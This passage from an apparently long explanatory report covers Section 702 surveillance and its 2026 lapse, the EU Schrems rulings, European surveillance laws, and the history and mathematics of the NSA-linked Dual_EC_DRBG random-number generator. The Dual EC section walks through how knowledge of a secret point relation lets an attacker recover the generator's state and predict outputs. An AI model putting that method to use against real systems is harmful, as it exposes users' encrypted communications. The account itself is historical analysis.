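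Officials now say that Section 702 contributes to 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary. The figure measures how much analysts use the material, but not how many of those articles would have been missing or wrong without it. PCLOB had asked that question, case by case, about the telephone records. In 2014 the board recommended that the government develop a proper method for measuring the value of its counterterrorism programmes.

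### Searching for Americans

When a foreign target writes to an American, the NSA collects both sides of the conversation, and the government may keep and use the American's part under certain rules. Nobody knows how many Americans' messages the databases hold. In 2014, PCLOB asked the government to start counting several things that would help estimate the number. FBI agents could search their system for an American's name or address and read the results.

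In 2014 the board saw no sign of deliberate abuse. The FBI had told the board that an agent looking into an ordinary crime was extremely unlikely to get any result from Section 702 data. But the FBI did not count its searches for Americans at the time, so neither it nor the board could tell how often agents made them.

For 2021 the FBI first reported 3.4 million searches for Americans and then revised the figure to 2.97 million, according to Reason's *Government Watchdog Calls Out Dangers in Section 702 Surveillance* (2023). About 1.9 million of these concerned possible victims of foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure. Many others lacked that justification. EPIC (2023) quoted PCLOB's second report on Section 702, published that September, which put the number of improper searches related to civil unrest between November 2020 and December 2021 in the "tens of thousands". The FISA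 Court had already disclosed that agents ran searches on people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The numbers then fell sharply. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, published by the intelligence agencies, gives the counts from 2022 onwards:

| Year | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.97 million (revised) |
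| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Some of the fall came from a software change. Until 2021 an agent's search included Section 702 data by default, and afterwards the agent had to ask for it. The default accounted for so many searches that agents seem often not to have needed the data. The intelligence agencies said the 2025 figure had "slightly increased" from the year before, though it rose by 34 per cent.

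Congress tried twice to restrain these searches. In January 2018, it renewed Section 702 until the end of 2023 and required the FBI to obtain a court order before reading the results of certain searches in ordinary criminal investigations. The requirement was so narrow that the FBI obtained no such orders through 2022. In April 2024, after a short extension, Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report* explains that the act wrote the FBI's newer approval rules into law and, with a few exceptions, banned searches intended only to find evidence of a crime. The act also widened the range of companies the government could compel to help. An amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

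### For and against a warrant

A warrant requirement would make the government convince a judge that it had probable cause to search for a particular American's messages. Supporters point out that the government never has to do this at present. It needs no warrant to collect the messages, because the target is a foreigner abroad, and none to search them, because it already has them. An FBI agent can therefore read an American's private correspondence without a judge having seen any reason to suspect that American.

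Opponents reply that the government obtained the messages lawfully and should be able to search them. Brand and Cook, the members of PCLOB who had dissented over the telephone records, called a search of existing data "a relatively non-intrusive investigative tool" that might reveal a link between a criminal case and a foreign plot. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, reviewed the programme in 2023 and also opposed a warrant rule. Such a rule would also make it harder to search for victims, as agents often do. If hackers have broken into a company, the FBI may want to look for the company's name in the hackers' messages, but it has no probable cause against the company to support a warrant.

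In 2023, PCLOB's majority proposed a compromise under which an agent could run a search, but the FISA Court would have to approve the search term before the agent saw the results (Marquis, 2023, *PCLOB's Split on FISA Section 702, Explained*). Two members dissented. The majority wanted to keep the programme and wrote in its report that the country was safer with Section 702 than without it.

The practical objection to court approval has weakened since then. The FBI makes 7,413 searches a year, or about twenty a day, and under the board's plan a judge would review only those that returned something. Victims could consent to a search, an exception included in the amendment that failed in 2024. The remaining objection is that agents sometimes need to follow up a weak lead before they have evidence, but that is true of most investigations, and warrants exist to limit what the police may do at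 that stage.

A federal court has sided with the supporters. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident whom the FBI arrested in 2011 on terrorism charges, challenged agents' searches for his messages. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* reports that in February 2025 a district court became the first to hold that the government needs a warrant for such searches, unless a recognized exception applies. The case went to the Second Circuit, the appeals court that had ruled against the telephone programme.

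### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 act extended Section 702 by only two years, to 20 April 2026. As the date approached, House votes on a five-year renewal and on the 18-month renewal President Trump wanted both failed, so Congress extended the law to 30 April, according to Michigan Public's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. The bill would have increased the penalties for abuse and made the FBI justify searches for Americans in writing, as ABC News (2026) reported, but it did not require a warrant. The Senate declined to take it up. The next day Congress agreed to a further extension of 45 days, which moved the deadline to 12 June.

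Senator Ron Wyden, who had questioned Clapper about the telephone records in 2013, supported this second extension in return for a promise to seek the release of a classified FISA Court opinion on Section 702, which the Justice Department had just given Congress. According to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026), the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to press for its release and asked the government to publish the court's March order within 15 days. The order was still secret in early December, so the public has been debating the renewal without the court's latest account of how the programme works.

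The warrant dispute had prevented a long renewal in April, but other disputes blocked the short one in June. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had run a housing agency, as acting Director of National Intelligence, and the Democrats refused to extend the law with Pulte about to take over. Trump also tied the extension to an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026). The Democrats objected less to the text of Section 702 than to who would be in charge of it. The law relies heavily on the executive branch to supervise itself, so its supporters needed to trust the officials in charge, and many had lost that trust by June.

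Section 702 expired on 12 June, but the collection did not stop. The law's transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they run out. The FISA Court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, so the NSA can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that companies can still challenge the government's demands, and that the court can hold them in contempt if they disobey its orders. In 2008, the court settled a similar question by enforcing a demand made under a temporary 2007 law that had since expired.

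If Congress does not act before then, the government will generally need an individual order, based on probable cause, for each target whose messages it collects inside the United States. In a letter of 6 June, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order would put the surveillance back on the president's own authority, where it began in 2001.

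The midterm elections in November gave the Democrats control of both houses from January 2027, and supporters of Section 702 now want to renew it before the new members arrive. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued for acting quickly because "it's going to be a very different 702" if Congress waits until next year. More than 25 civil society groups objected that adding it to the defence bill without a proper debate would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure". Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in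 the defence bill.

None of the proposals for a warrant would protect foreigners, because they cover only searches for Americans. The 349,823 targets are by definition foreigners. In 2014, PCLOB had put off the question of their privacy to address it in a wider review that Obama had ordered. Access Now's *PCLOB report fails to consider the rights of non-U.S. persons* criticized the board for proposing no reform for the people the programme affected most.

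### Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield

Foreigners could not vote in American elections, but the European Union could make it harder for American companies to receive Europeans' data. Its law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. In 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved the Safe Harbour scheme, under which American companies promised to follow privacy principles. In June 2013 Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection commissioner that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States. He argued that after Snowden's disclosures nobody could believe the data was safe there. The commissioner refused to investigate because the Commission had approved Safe Harbour. Schrems went to court, and an Irish judge referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice.

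In January 2014 Obama responded to foreign anger with Presidential Policy Directive 28. It required the intelligence agencies to respect the privacy of all people regardless of nationality and to make their collection "as tailored as feasible". This was a real change, because American policy had until then given little weight to foreigners' privacy. But the directive was an instruction from the president to his own officials and gave foreigners no right to sue.

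On 6 October 2015, in *Schrems I*, the Court of Justice struck down the Commission's approval of Safe Harbour. It held that the Commission could approve a country only if the protection there was "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. The Commission had never established that American law limited the government's access to transferred data or gave Europeans an effective remedy. The judges added that a law allowing the authorities general access to the content of communications would violate the essence of the right to privacy, and that a law giving people no legal means to see, correct or delete their data would violate the essence of the right to judicial protection.

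The Advocate General, who advises the court, had written that PRISM gave the NSA "unrestricted access to mass data". Future of Privacy Forum (2015), a Washington think tank, disputed this and described PRISM and upstream collection as reasonable and lawful. PCLOB's account of individually selected addresses shows that the think tank was right about PRISM. But the court did not itself decide how PRISM worked, and the lack of a remedy did not depend on it, because a European whom the NSA had targeted by mistake had nowhere to complain, however carefully the agency chose its other targets.

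More than 4,000 companies had used Safe Harbour. In July 2016 the Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, which relied on the limits in Obama's directive. To supply the missing remedy, the United States appointed an ombudsperson in the State Department who would look into Europeans' complaints about surveillance.

Schrems had continued his case, and on 16 July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield as well. In *Schrems II* the judges examined American law itself and found two main faults. First, Section 702 did not confine surveillance to what was strictly necessary. It set no clear limits on the surveillance of foreigners, and the FISA Court approved yearly programmes without checking whether the NSA had properly chosen each target. The court objected similarly to collection from cables outside the United States under Executive Order 12333. Second, Europeans still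 had no effective remedy. Obama's directive gave them no rights they could enforce in court, and the ombudsperson was part of the executive and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

### A new court and a weakened board

President Biden tried to answer both objections with Executive Order 14086 of October 2022. The order required American signals intelligence to be necessary for a defined purpose and proportionate to it. It also created a two-stage complaints procedure. An official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates first, and the complainant can then appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government and whose decisions bind the agencies. The complainant learns only that the court found no violation or that it ordered a suitable remedy, not whether the NSA had collected anything.

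In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States without adequate protection after *Schrems II*. Two months later the Commission approved a third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, on the basis of Biden's order. The Commission relied partly on PCLOB, which was to review how the agencies carried out the order and whether the complaints procedure worked.

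On 27 January 2025 President Trump removed PCLOB's three Democratic members, including Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, who had criticized the cost of the second telephone programme. That left the board with one member, two short of a quorum. Felten and LeBlanc sued, and in May Judge Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's violations in 2009, ruled that the removals were unlawful. An appeals court suspended his order that summer. The removals showed that a president could easily disable a safeguard on which an international agreement relied. Biden's order is similarly vulnerable because any president can revoke it.

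Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had already challenged the Data Privacy Framework in the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice. On 3 September 2025 the General Court rejected his case. It held that the Data Protection Review Court was independent enough, because the Attorney General could dismiss its judges only for good cause and the government could not interfere in their work. It also held that European law did not require a judge to approve bulk collection in advance, as long as a court could review it afterwards.

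The ruling was a limited success for the framework. The General Court judged American law as it stood in July 2023, when the Commission approved the framework, so it did not take the removals of January 2025 into account. It left the Commission to watch for later changes and suspend the framework if necessary. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. That court had struck down both earlier agreements, partly because neither provided an independent remedy.

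The litigation changed American practice. In 2013 Europeans had no procedure for complaining about the NSA, and ten years later there was a court with binding powers, though a secretive one. The United States made this change because the threat to American companies' business gave it a reason to care what Europeans would accept. Criticism from PCLOB and protests from foreign governments had not been enough.

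### The "Snowden paradox"

Several European governments responded to the disclosures by passing laws that allowed what their agencies had been doing in secret. The French researcher Félix Tréguer called this the "Snowden paradox" because exposure was supposed to restrain mass surveillance but led governments to legalize it.

Britain's GCHQ had run Tempora, a program that intercepted traffic on fibre-optic cables, under a 2000 law whose wording gave the public little idea that such an operation was possible. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 openly authorized bulk interception, bulk hacking and the use of large sets of personal data. It also gave the government a new power to make internet companies keep records for up to a year of the services each customer connects to. In return, the act introduced a "double lock", under which a minister still signs the most intrusive warrants but a senior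 judge must approve them before they take effect.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled on the older British law in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* on 25 May 2021. The court found that the law had violated the right to privacy in three ways. Ministers had authorized bulk interception without independent approval, their warrants had not stated what kinds of search terms GCHQ would use, and GCHQ staff had been able to use terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. The law had also given journalists' sources too little protection. But the court held that bulk interception could be lawful if there were safeguards at each stage. One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, thought this opened the way to mass surveillance in Europe.

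Germany went through a similar sequence with a different result. A parliamentary inquiry that began in 2014 learned that the country's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had searched its intercepts using terms supplied by the NSA, some aimed at European targets. In 2016 parliament passed a law that expressly allowed the BND to intercept foreigners' communications passing through Germany. Journalists and the group Reporters Without Borders challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court found it unconstitutional on 19 May 2020.

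The German judges held that the constitution protects foreigners abroad against German surveillance. American courts have given foreigners abroad no comparable protection. The German surveillance law had failed to recognize this right and did not limit the purposes of surveillance precisely enough. It also lacked proper protection for journalists and lawyers, adequate rules for sharing data with other countries, and strong independent oversight. But the court, like the judges in Strasbourg, accepted that the state could intercept foreign communications on a large scale under a better law. Parliament passed one in 2021 and set up an independent council, with members drawn from the senior judiciary, to approve and review the BND's surveillance.

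The paradox therefore holds for the powers themselves. Britain and Germany kept large-scale interception, and the number of Section 702 targets has nearly quadrupled since 2013. The main exception is the American telephone programme, which Congress banned. That programme had also produced the fewest results, and governments were much more willing to give up useless programmes than effective ones.

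Defenders of the new laws reply that legalization was a gain. While Tempora and the BND's interception were secret, people could neither vote against them nor effectively challenge them in court. After parliament wrote the BND's powers into a statute, journalists who feared that the BND might intercept their messages challenged the statute in court and won. British voters can now read what GCHQ may do and elect people who would change it. In terms of securitization, the governments put the exceptional measure before the audience, which they had not done in 2001.

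This reply is mostly convincing, but it has two limits. Parliaments voted after the programmes had been running for years, when agencies depended on them and could warn of the danger of switching them off. Acceptance under those conditions is worth something, but less than acceptance in advance. A national parliament also cannot consent for foreigners, who make up most of the people under this kind of surveillance. The German court went furthest in addressing this problem by giving foreigners rights that do not depend on the goodwill of the government in office.

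## How the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor worked and became a standard

Dual_EC_DRBG ("Dual EC") is a random-number generator that NIST accepted from the NSA as a tool for protecting computers. It therefore reached the public through the NSA's information assurance mission, whereas the telephone programme and Section 702 served its signals intelligence mission. The generator uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. Cryptographers explained this publicly in 2007, but NIST did not withdraw the generator until 2014, after Snowden's documents suggested that the weakness was deliberate.

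### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

A cipher protects a message only if nobody can guess the key, so computers have to choose keys at random. They can collect true randomness from physical processes, but too slowly for a busy website that needs new keys for every visitor. Software therefore uses this randomness to choose a short secret number, called the seed, and feeds it to a deterministic generator. The generator computes a long series of numbers that look random but are always the same for a given seed.

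The generator keeps a secret number called its state. When a program requests a random number, the generator calculates a new state from the old one and then an output from the new state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output. A generator is therefore safe only if working back from an output to the state is practically impossible.

At the start of a secure connection, a web server sends the browser a random number that any eavesdropper can read. The server may then use another number from the same generator to create the connection's secret key. An eavesdropper who can work out the generator's internal state from the first number can calculate the second and read everything that follows.

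### Multiplying points on a curve

Dual EC produces its numbers with an elliptic curve, which is the set of points whose coordinates satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. Cryptographers use only whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. With the prime 17, the point (5,1) lies on this curve, because 5³ + 2·5 + 2 = 137 leaves a remainder of 1, and so does 1².

Adding any two points on the curve by a geometric rule gives another point on the curve. Adding k copies of a point Q gives the multiple kQ. Even very large multiples are quick to calculate by repeated doubling: 2Q, 4Q, 8Q and so on. Reaching 1000Q this way takes 14 additions instead of 999.

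Recovering k from Q and kQ is much harder. Cryptographers call this the discrete logarithm problem. The most widely used curve in the Dual EC standard, P-256, has 256-bit coordinates, which are up to 78 decimal digits long. Nobody has published a way to recover k on that curve with an ordinary computer in a realistic time.

On the small curve, by contrast, one can simply look k up. The point Q = (5,1) has 18 multiples. The next one, 19Q, is the curve's equivalent of zero, and then the series starts again. Dual EC uses only the x-coordinates:

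| k | 1 or 18 | 2 or 17 | 3 or 16 | 4 or 15 | 5 or 14 | 6 or 13 | 7 or 12 | 8 or 11 | 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x-coordinate of kQ | 5 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 13 | 7 |

Each x-coordinate appears twice because every point has a mirror image with the same x and the opposite y.

### From one output to all the others

The standard gives every user the same two points, P and Q. *Description of Dual EC*, a page on the Project Bullrun website, sets out the procedure. If the current state is s, the generator does two things:

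1. It multiplies P by s and takes the x-coordinate of the result as the new state: t = x(sP).
2. It multiplies Q by t, takes the x-coordinate x(tQ), removes the top 16 bits and outputs the remaining 240.

For the next number, the generator repeats both steps with t in place of s. Someone who sees the output and works out the point tQ still cannot find t without solving the discrete logarithm problem, which was the argument for the design.

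Because P-256 has a prime number of points, P is a multiple of Q, so P = dQ for some number d. An attacker who knows d can multiply the point tQ by it without knowing t. Since d(tQ) = t(dQ) = tP, the result is the point whose x-coordinate the generator will use as its next state.

The small curve can illustrate this if we skip the removal of bits. Let Q = (5,1) and d = 3, so that P = 3Q = (10,6), and suppose the state is 2. The generator calculates 2P = 6Q. Its x-coordinate in the table, 16, becomes the new state. The generator then calculates 16Q and outputs its x-coordinate, 10.

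The attacker sees only the 10. Two points have that x-coordinate, (10,6) and (10,11), and either works. The first is 3Q, and multiplying it by 3 gives 9Q, whose x-coordinate is 7. The attacker predicts that the next state will be 7 and the next output x(7Q), which is 0. The generator calculates 16P, or 48Q. Because the multiples repeat after 19, this is the same as 10Q, whose x-coordinate is also 7, and the generator outputs 0. The attacker can now predict every later output, starting with 16 and 9.

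In the real generator, the 16 missing bits delay the attacker only slightly. Of the 65,536 ways to fill them in, about 32,000 correspond to points on the curve. The attacker multiplies each of these points by d, works out what the next output would be and compares it with the real one. In their 2007 slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, Shumow and Ferguson described testing this attack on P-256 with a replacement for Q whose secret number they knew. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output, just over one block, were enough to identify the state.

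P is the curve's usual starting point, so whether someone could know d depends on where Q came from. *The basic back door*, another Project Bullrun page, explains how a designer could plant the secret. The designer picks a number e, publishes Q = eP and easily calculates d from e. On the small curve e is 13, since 13P = 39Q = Q. A designer who wanted to reassure users would instead publish an arbitrary phrase, scramble it with a standard function and use the result as the x-coordinate of Q. Anyone could repeat the calculation, and nobody, including the designer, would know d. NIST's standard printed Q without explaining its origin.

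### Through ANSI and ISO

*Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) points out that none of the documents that introduced Dual EC named its designer. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer and one of the 2006 standard's two official authors, confirmed the NSA's role in his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, writing that P and Q came "ultimately from designers of Dual EC DRBG at NSA".

Work on the standard began around 1998 in a banking committee of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that oversees industry standards. It made little progress until about 2003, when it became mainly a project of the NSA and NIST, with some help from Canada's signals intelligence agency. Kostyuk and Landau consider ANSI a clever place for the NSA to start. Academic cryptographers had tested the candidates for AES thoroughly, but few universities pay for ANSI membership. Universities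 also have no seat in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies.

ISO was already writing its own standard for random-number generators, without Dual EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement based on ANSI's unfinished work. According to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), the replacement included a full description of the generator, with the same points that NIST later adopted. ISO published its standard in 2005 with Dual EC included. The generator was already part of an international standard when NIST finished its own version, although hardly any independent experts had examined it.

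NIST held a public workshop on random numbers in July 2004. Several NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC. It was obviously slow, which Johnson justified by promising "increased assurance". Breaking Dual EC was supposed to be as hard as solving a famous mathematical problem, while the other generators relied on ciphers and scrambling functions that seemed strong because nobody had broken them.

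NIST could not check this promise itself. In notes in an internal draft, Kelsey asked Johnson or "one of the NSA guys" to look over the section on Dual EC, and admitted, "I'm really blowing smoke here." He later wrote in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) that NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise in elliptic curves that it lacked. The NSA therefore supplied both the design and much of the advice on whether it was sound. NIST had been similarly dependent on the NSA in the 1970s.

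On 27 October 2004, Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key", meaning that somebody had picked a secret number and multiplied P by it. Johnson added that Q could also have come from a procedure that others could check, "but NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood why this mattered.

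### Warnings before publication

At least three people on or around the ANSI committee had worked out the attack by 2005. Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian encryption company, described it in a provisional patent application that January. *Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow* quotes the application at length. Brown and Vanstone explained that anyone who knew the secret relationship between the points could determine "all future states and output" of the generator. They proposed ways to use this to give police access to encrypted messages, and ways to prevent it, including a checkable Q like the one Johnson could not discuss.

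The US patent office sent the application to the Department of Defense, which can ask the office to keep an invention secret. In February 2006 an NSA reviewer recommended against secrecy, and the full text became public that July. The reviewer may not have known about any backdoor, and Certicom would have learned from a secrecy order that it had found something important, so the recommendation is weak evidence that the agency had nothing to hide. The review does show that the NSA had a written explanation of the attack before NIST published the standard. Certicom did not publicize its discovery, and outsiders barely noticed the application until December 2013. Brown said later that he had tried to make the possibility known "at first quietly".

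Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at Microsoft, reported the same attack to the ANSI committee in 2005, according to Kelsey. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. It also said it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own. Kelsey recalled that the backdoor "didn't seem like a real threat". He thought the obvious solution was to replace both points with checkable ones, but at least one manufacturer had already built a product with the originals.

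NIST instead added an appendix on generating alternative points, but made the option almost useless. The standard advised users to keep the original points "to avoid using potentially weak points". It also required the original points for certification under FIPS 140-2, which companies need to sell encryption products to federal agencies. As far as Kelsey knew, nobody ever used alternative points. Matthew Green's *A few more notes on NSA random number generators* (2013) adds that the ANSI and ISO drafts contained no method for generating them.

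NIST accepted public comments on its draft from 16 December 2005 to 1 February 2006. Two of the six submissions in NIST's *Comments Received on SP 800-90* (2006) concerned how the algorithm's parameters were chosen. Robert Zuccherato, the chief cryptographer at Entrust, wrote that generating both points randomly was probably the best method for security. Kristin Lauter, writing for Microsoft, said the company generally preferred parameters that anyone could generate or verify "through an open and transparent process". Neither comment mentioned a backdoor, but properly following either suggestion would have prevented one.

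Zuccherato also questioned how few bits the generator threw away, citing research suggesting that less than half of an x-coordinate might be safe to use. In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the output was biased, so one could guess the next bit slightly more often than by chance. In May, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006) measured the same bias in another way in *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator*.

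They counted how many points on the curve could have produced a given 240-bit output. For a string of truly random bits, the average is 65,536. The generator is more likely to output a string that more points can produce, so the average for its real output was about 65,537. This tiny difference accumulates over many blocks. They calculated that an ordinary PC, given 4,000 blocks at a time, could tell Dual EC's output from truly random bits about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

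The bias on its own would hardly have helped anyone read a message. Brown and Gjøsteen later argued in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number Generator* that it was harmless when people used the numbers to make keys. But it undermined the case for Dual EC, which was about a thousand times slower than its rivals and whose only advantage was its mathematical assurance. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko had refuted the claim of randomness without solving the discrete logarithm problem. They also noted that the draft contained no proof of security, only an informal discussion, and concluded that there were "no reasons to use this generator".

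If the generator had output 176 bits per block instead of 240, as Schoenmakers and Sidorenko suggested, this would have dealt with both the bias and the backdoor. Their test would have become impractical, and the owner of d would have had to try 2^80 ways of filling in the missing bits, more than a million billion billion, instead of 65,536. Their paper did not mention a backdoor, but NIST could have closed it without knowing about it by making this change to correct the bias.

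Both papers arrived after the deadline for comments, but so did others that NIST acted on, and its staff were still editing the text in May. In June 2006 NIST published the standard, Special Publication 800-90. Its four approved generators included Dual EC, which still had its bias and its original points. The NSA's co-authors appeared only in the acknowledgements. Kelsey later wrote that the editors had "ignored or minimized feedback from outside" and that Dual EC "had a champion" among them. Public consultation had made AES trustworthy, but it did little good here because the editors were free to disregard the experts' comments.

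### The change of March 2007 and the public warning

Nine months later NIST revised the algorithm. The 2006 version let a program mix fresh data, such as the time, into the state before each request, which often defeated the backdoor. The attacker could still calculate tP from a short output, but the generator had mixed new data into t before multiplying by P, so its next state was no longer x(tP). The 2007 version added another multiplication by P at the end of each request, before any new data came in. The attacker could again recover the state x(tP) and then had to guess only the fresh data, if the program used any.

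The official reason for the revision was to protect earlier random numbers if a thief stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues reply that a simpler and faster change would have given full protection without helping anyone who knew d. That makes the revision suspicious, but it is weak evidence by itself, because the revision had a security purpose and a designer who had planned the backdoor carefully from the start might have been expected to get it right in 2006.

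Ferguson and Dan Shumow, a colleague at Microsoft, described the attack in public on 21 August 2007, in a short talk at the annual Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. In their last slides, they said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer had the secret number. In a paper at the same conference, Brown and Gjøsteen proved that the generator's points would look random under certain assumptions, but their proof required Q to be random. They noted that an adversary who knew d could recover the secret state from the output.

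The wider public learned of the problem that November from a magazine article, *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier, 2007), which urged readers not to use Dual EC "under any circumstances". But Schneier could not see why the NSA had wanted it, since the trapdoor was "public, and rather obvious" and the generator was too slow for anyone to choose willingly. This was a good reason to doubt that the agency had planned a backdoor, assuming engineers would choose their generator on its merits.

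NIST wrote to Schneier that it would not withdraw the algorithm because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. Kostyuk and Landau point out that NIST mistakenly asked whether someone had corrupted the algorithm instead of whether someone could have. A lack of evidence is a poor test for this kind of backdoor because a Q generated from a secret number looks exactly like one generated from a public phrase. Only a record of how the designer produced Q can show which it is, and NIST knew that the NSA's record was classified.

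### The evidence of intent

The mathematics proves that a backdoor was possible, because the number d exists whichever point the NSA chose, and the agency could easily have known it. This proof does not show whether somebody at the NSA kept the number, destroyed it or never calculated it. Because the agency chose the points in secret, it had no convincing way to show that it was innocent.

Johnson's email is the strongest public evidence from before the leak. The NSA may have had an honest reason to keep its own points, since it said devices already used them. But NIST could have met that need by approving the NSA's points as an extra option and recommending a checkable pair to everyone else. The need to certify old devices also does not explain why the NSA forbade Johnson to discuss a safer method in public, an instruction with no obvious defensive purpose.

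The NSA's leaked budget request showed that the agency had a programme to weaken commercial encryption, but the request did not mention Dual EC and dates from several years after NIST published the standard. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness found by the two Microsoft cryptographers, and that the agency had written the standard and pushed it on ISO. The newspaper's first article did not name Dual EC, but the description fitted no other standard, and the newspaper named it a few days later.

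One memo called the effort at ISO "a challenge in finesse". Another passage, which an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Dual EC DRBG* takes from the newspaper, said the NSA eventually became the standard's "sole editor". These phrases show that the agency worked hard to control the text and was pleased with its success. But an official might have written the same about an honest proposal, and readers cannot check the context. According to Surf Wiki's *Dual EC DRBG*, a copy of a later Wikipedia article, the documents said to confirm the backdoor have never become public. People therefore have to rely on the reporters' reading of the most direct evidence.

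Richard George offered the fullest defence of the NSA. He had been technical director of its defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, from 2003 to 2011. In a talk in May 2014 he said the agency had wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and had assured NIST that nobody else would adopt it, because "it looks ugly, it's really slow". He added that the NSA had been happy for others to use any parameters they liked.

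This is partly plausible, because it would explain why the NSA cared about certification and why it proposed a generator that was so unattractive to everyone else. But under the certification rule, most commercial users could not in practice choose their own parameters. An agency that wanted a generator only for its own equipment also had no obvious need to put it into an international standard. Nor did it need to pay the company RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in software for other people's products, as Reuters reported in December 2013.

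George also said he had challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in real life, and that nobody had. Shumow and Ferguson had done this for the bare algorithm in 2007. A team that included Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen had done it for commercial encryption software and posted a paper on it a month before George spoke.

Another coincidence dates from 2008, when Margaret Salter of the NSA co-wrote Extended Random, a proposal for computers to send longer public random numbers at the start of secure connections. The stated reason was that the existing 224 bits were too few for high-security use, but Bernstein and colleagues know of no attack that comes close to exploiting that length. In a typical connection, the longer numbers would have let the Dual EC attack succeed with about 65,000 times less computation.

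A deliberate backdoor is by far the best explanation of the whole record. The alternative is that the NSA rejected a checkable point, silenced a man who wanted to discuss it, promoted a slow and biased generator in three standards bodies and paid for its use, all without intending to exploit it. An innocent explanation can usually be found for each fact in such cases, so "you never really get absolute proof", as Green put it in *The strange story of "Extended Random"*. It is still an inference that the agency kept d and used it. Nobody outside the agency has seen d, and even Kelsey, who called the episode a "disaster" in 2015, wrote only that the NSA "is alleged" to have chosen the points for this purpose.

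That uncertainty does not excuse the NSA's conduct towards NIST. The agency was NIST's expert adviser on security. It knew by 2005 at the latest that whoever generated the points could keep a secret value and use it to predict the random numbers of anyone using those points, yet it would not let NIST replace the points.

### A backdoor that only its maker can open

The best argument for a backdoor like this is that it does not weaken encryption for everyone. The short key that the NSA had pressed for in the 1970s helped anyone with a powerful enough computer. A foreign spy who wants to exploit Dual EC has to find d, which means solving the discrete logarithm problem on P-256. If the NSA alone knows d, it can read its targets' messages while a hospital that uses the same software remains protected against Russia, China and ordinary criminals. The budget request rested on the same assumption.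 On this view, such a backdoor need not bring the NSA's two missions into conflict, as an ordinary software flaw does.

The argument is correct about the mathematics, but it depends on one number staying secret for as long as anyone uses the generator. Users of elliptic curves normally each have a separate secret, so an attacker who solves one problem harms one user. Schneier pointed out in 2007 that anyone who solved a single problem for Dual EC would have "the keys to the kingdom". A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could compute the secret number. A thief or a disloyal employee could also take it from the NSA, which lost control of a large archive of its secrets in 2013.

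Whoever chooses Q controls the backdoor, so an intruder who can alter a company's software can also exploit it without d, by replacing Q with a point of their own. Intruders did this to the network equipment maker Juniper, whose customers had never agreed to a backdoor.

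## Dual EC in products: RSA Security and Juniper

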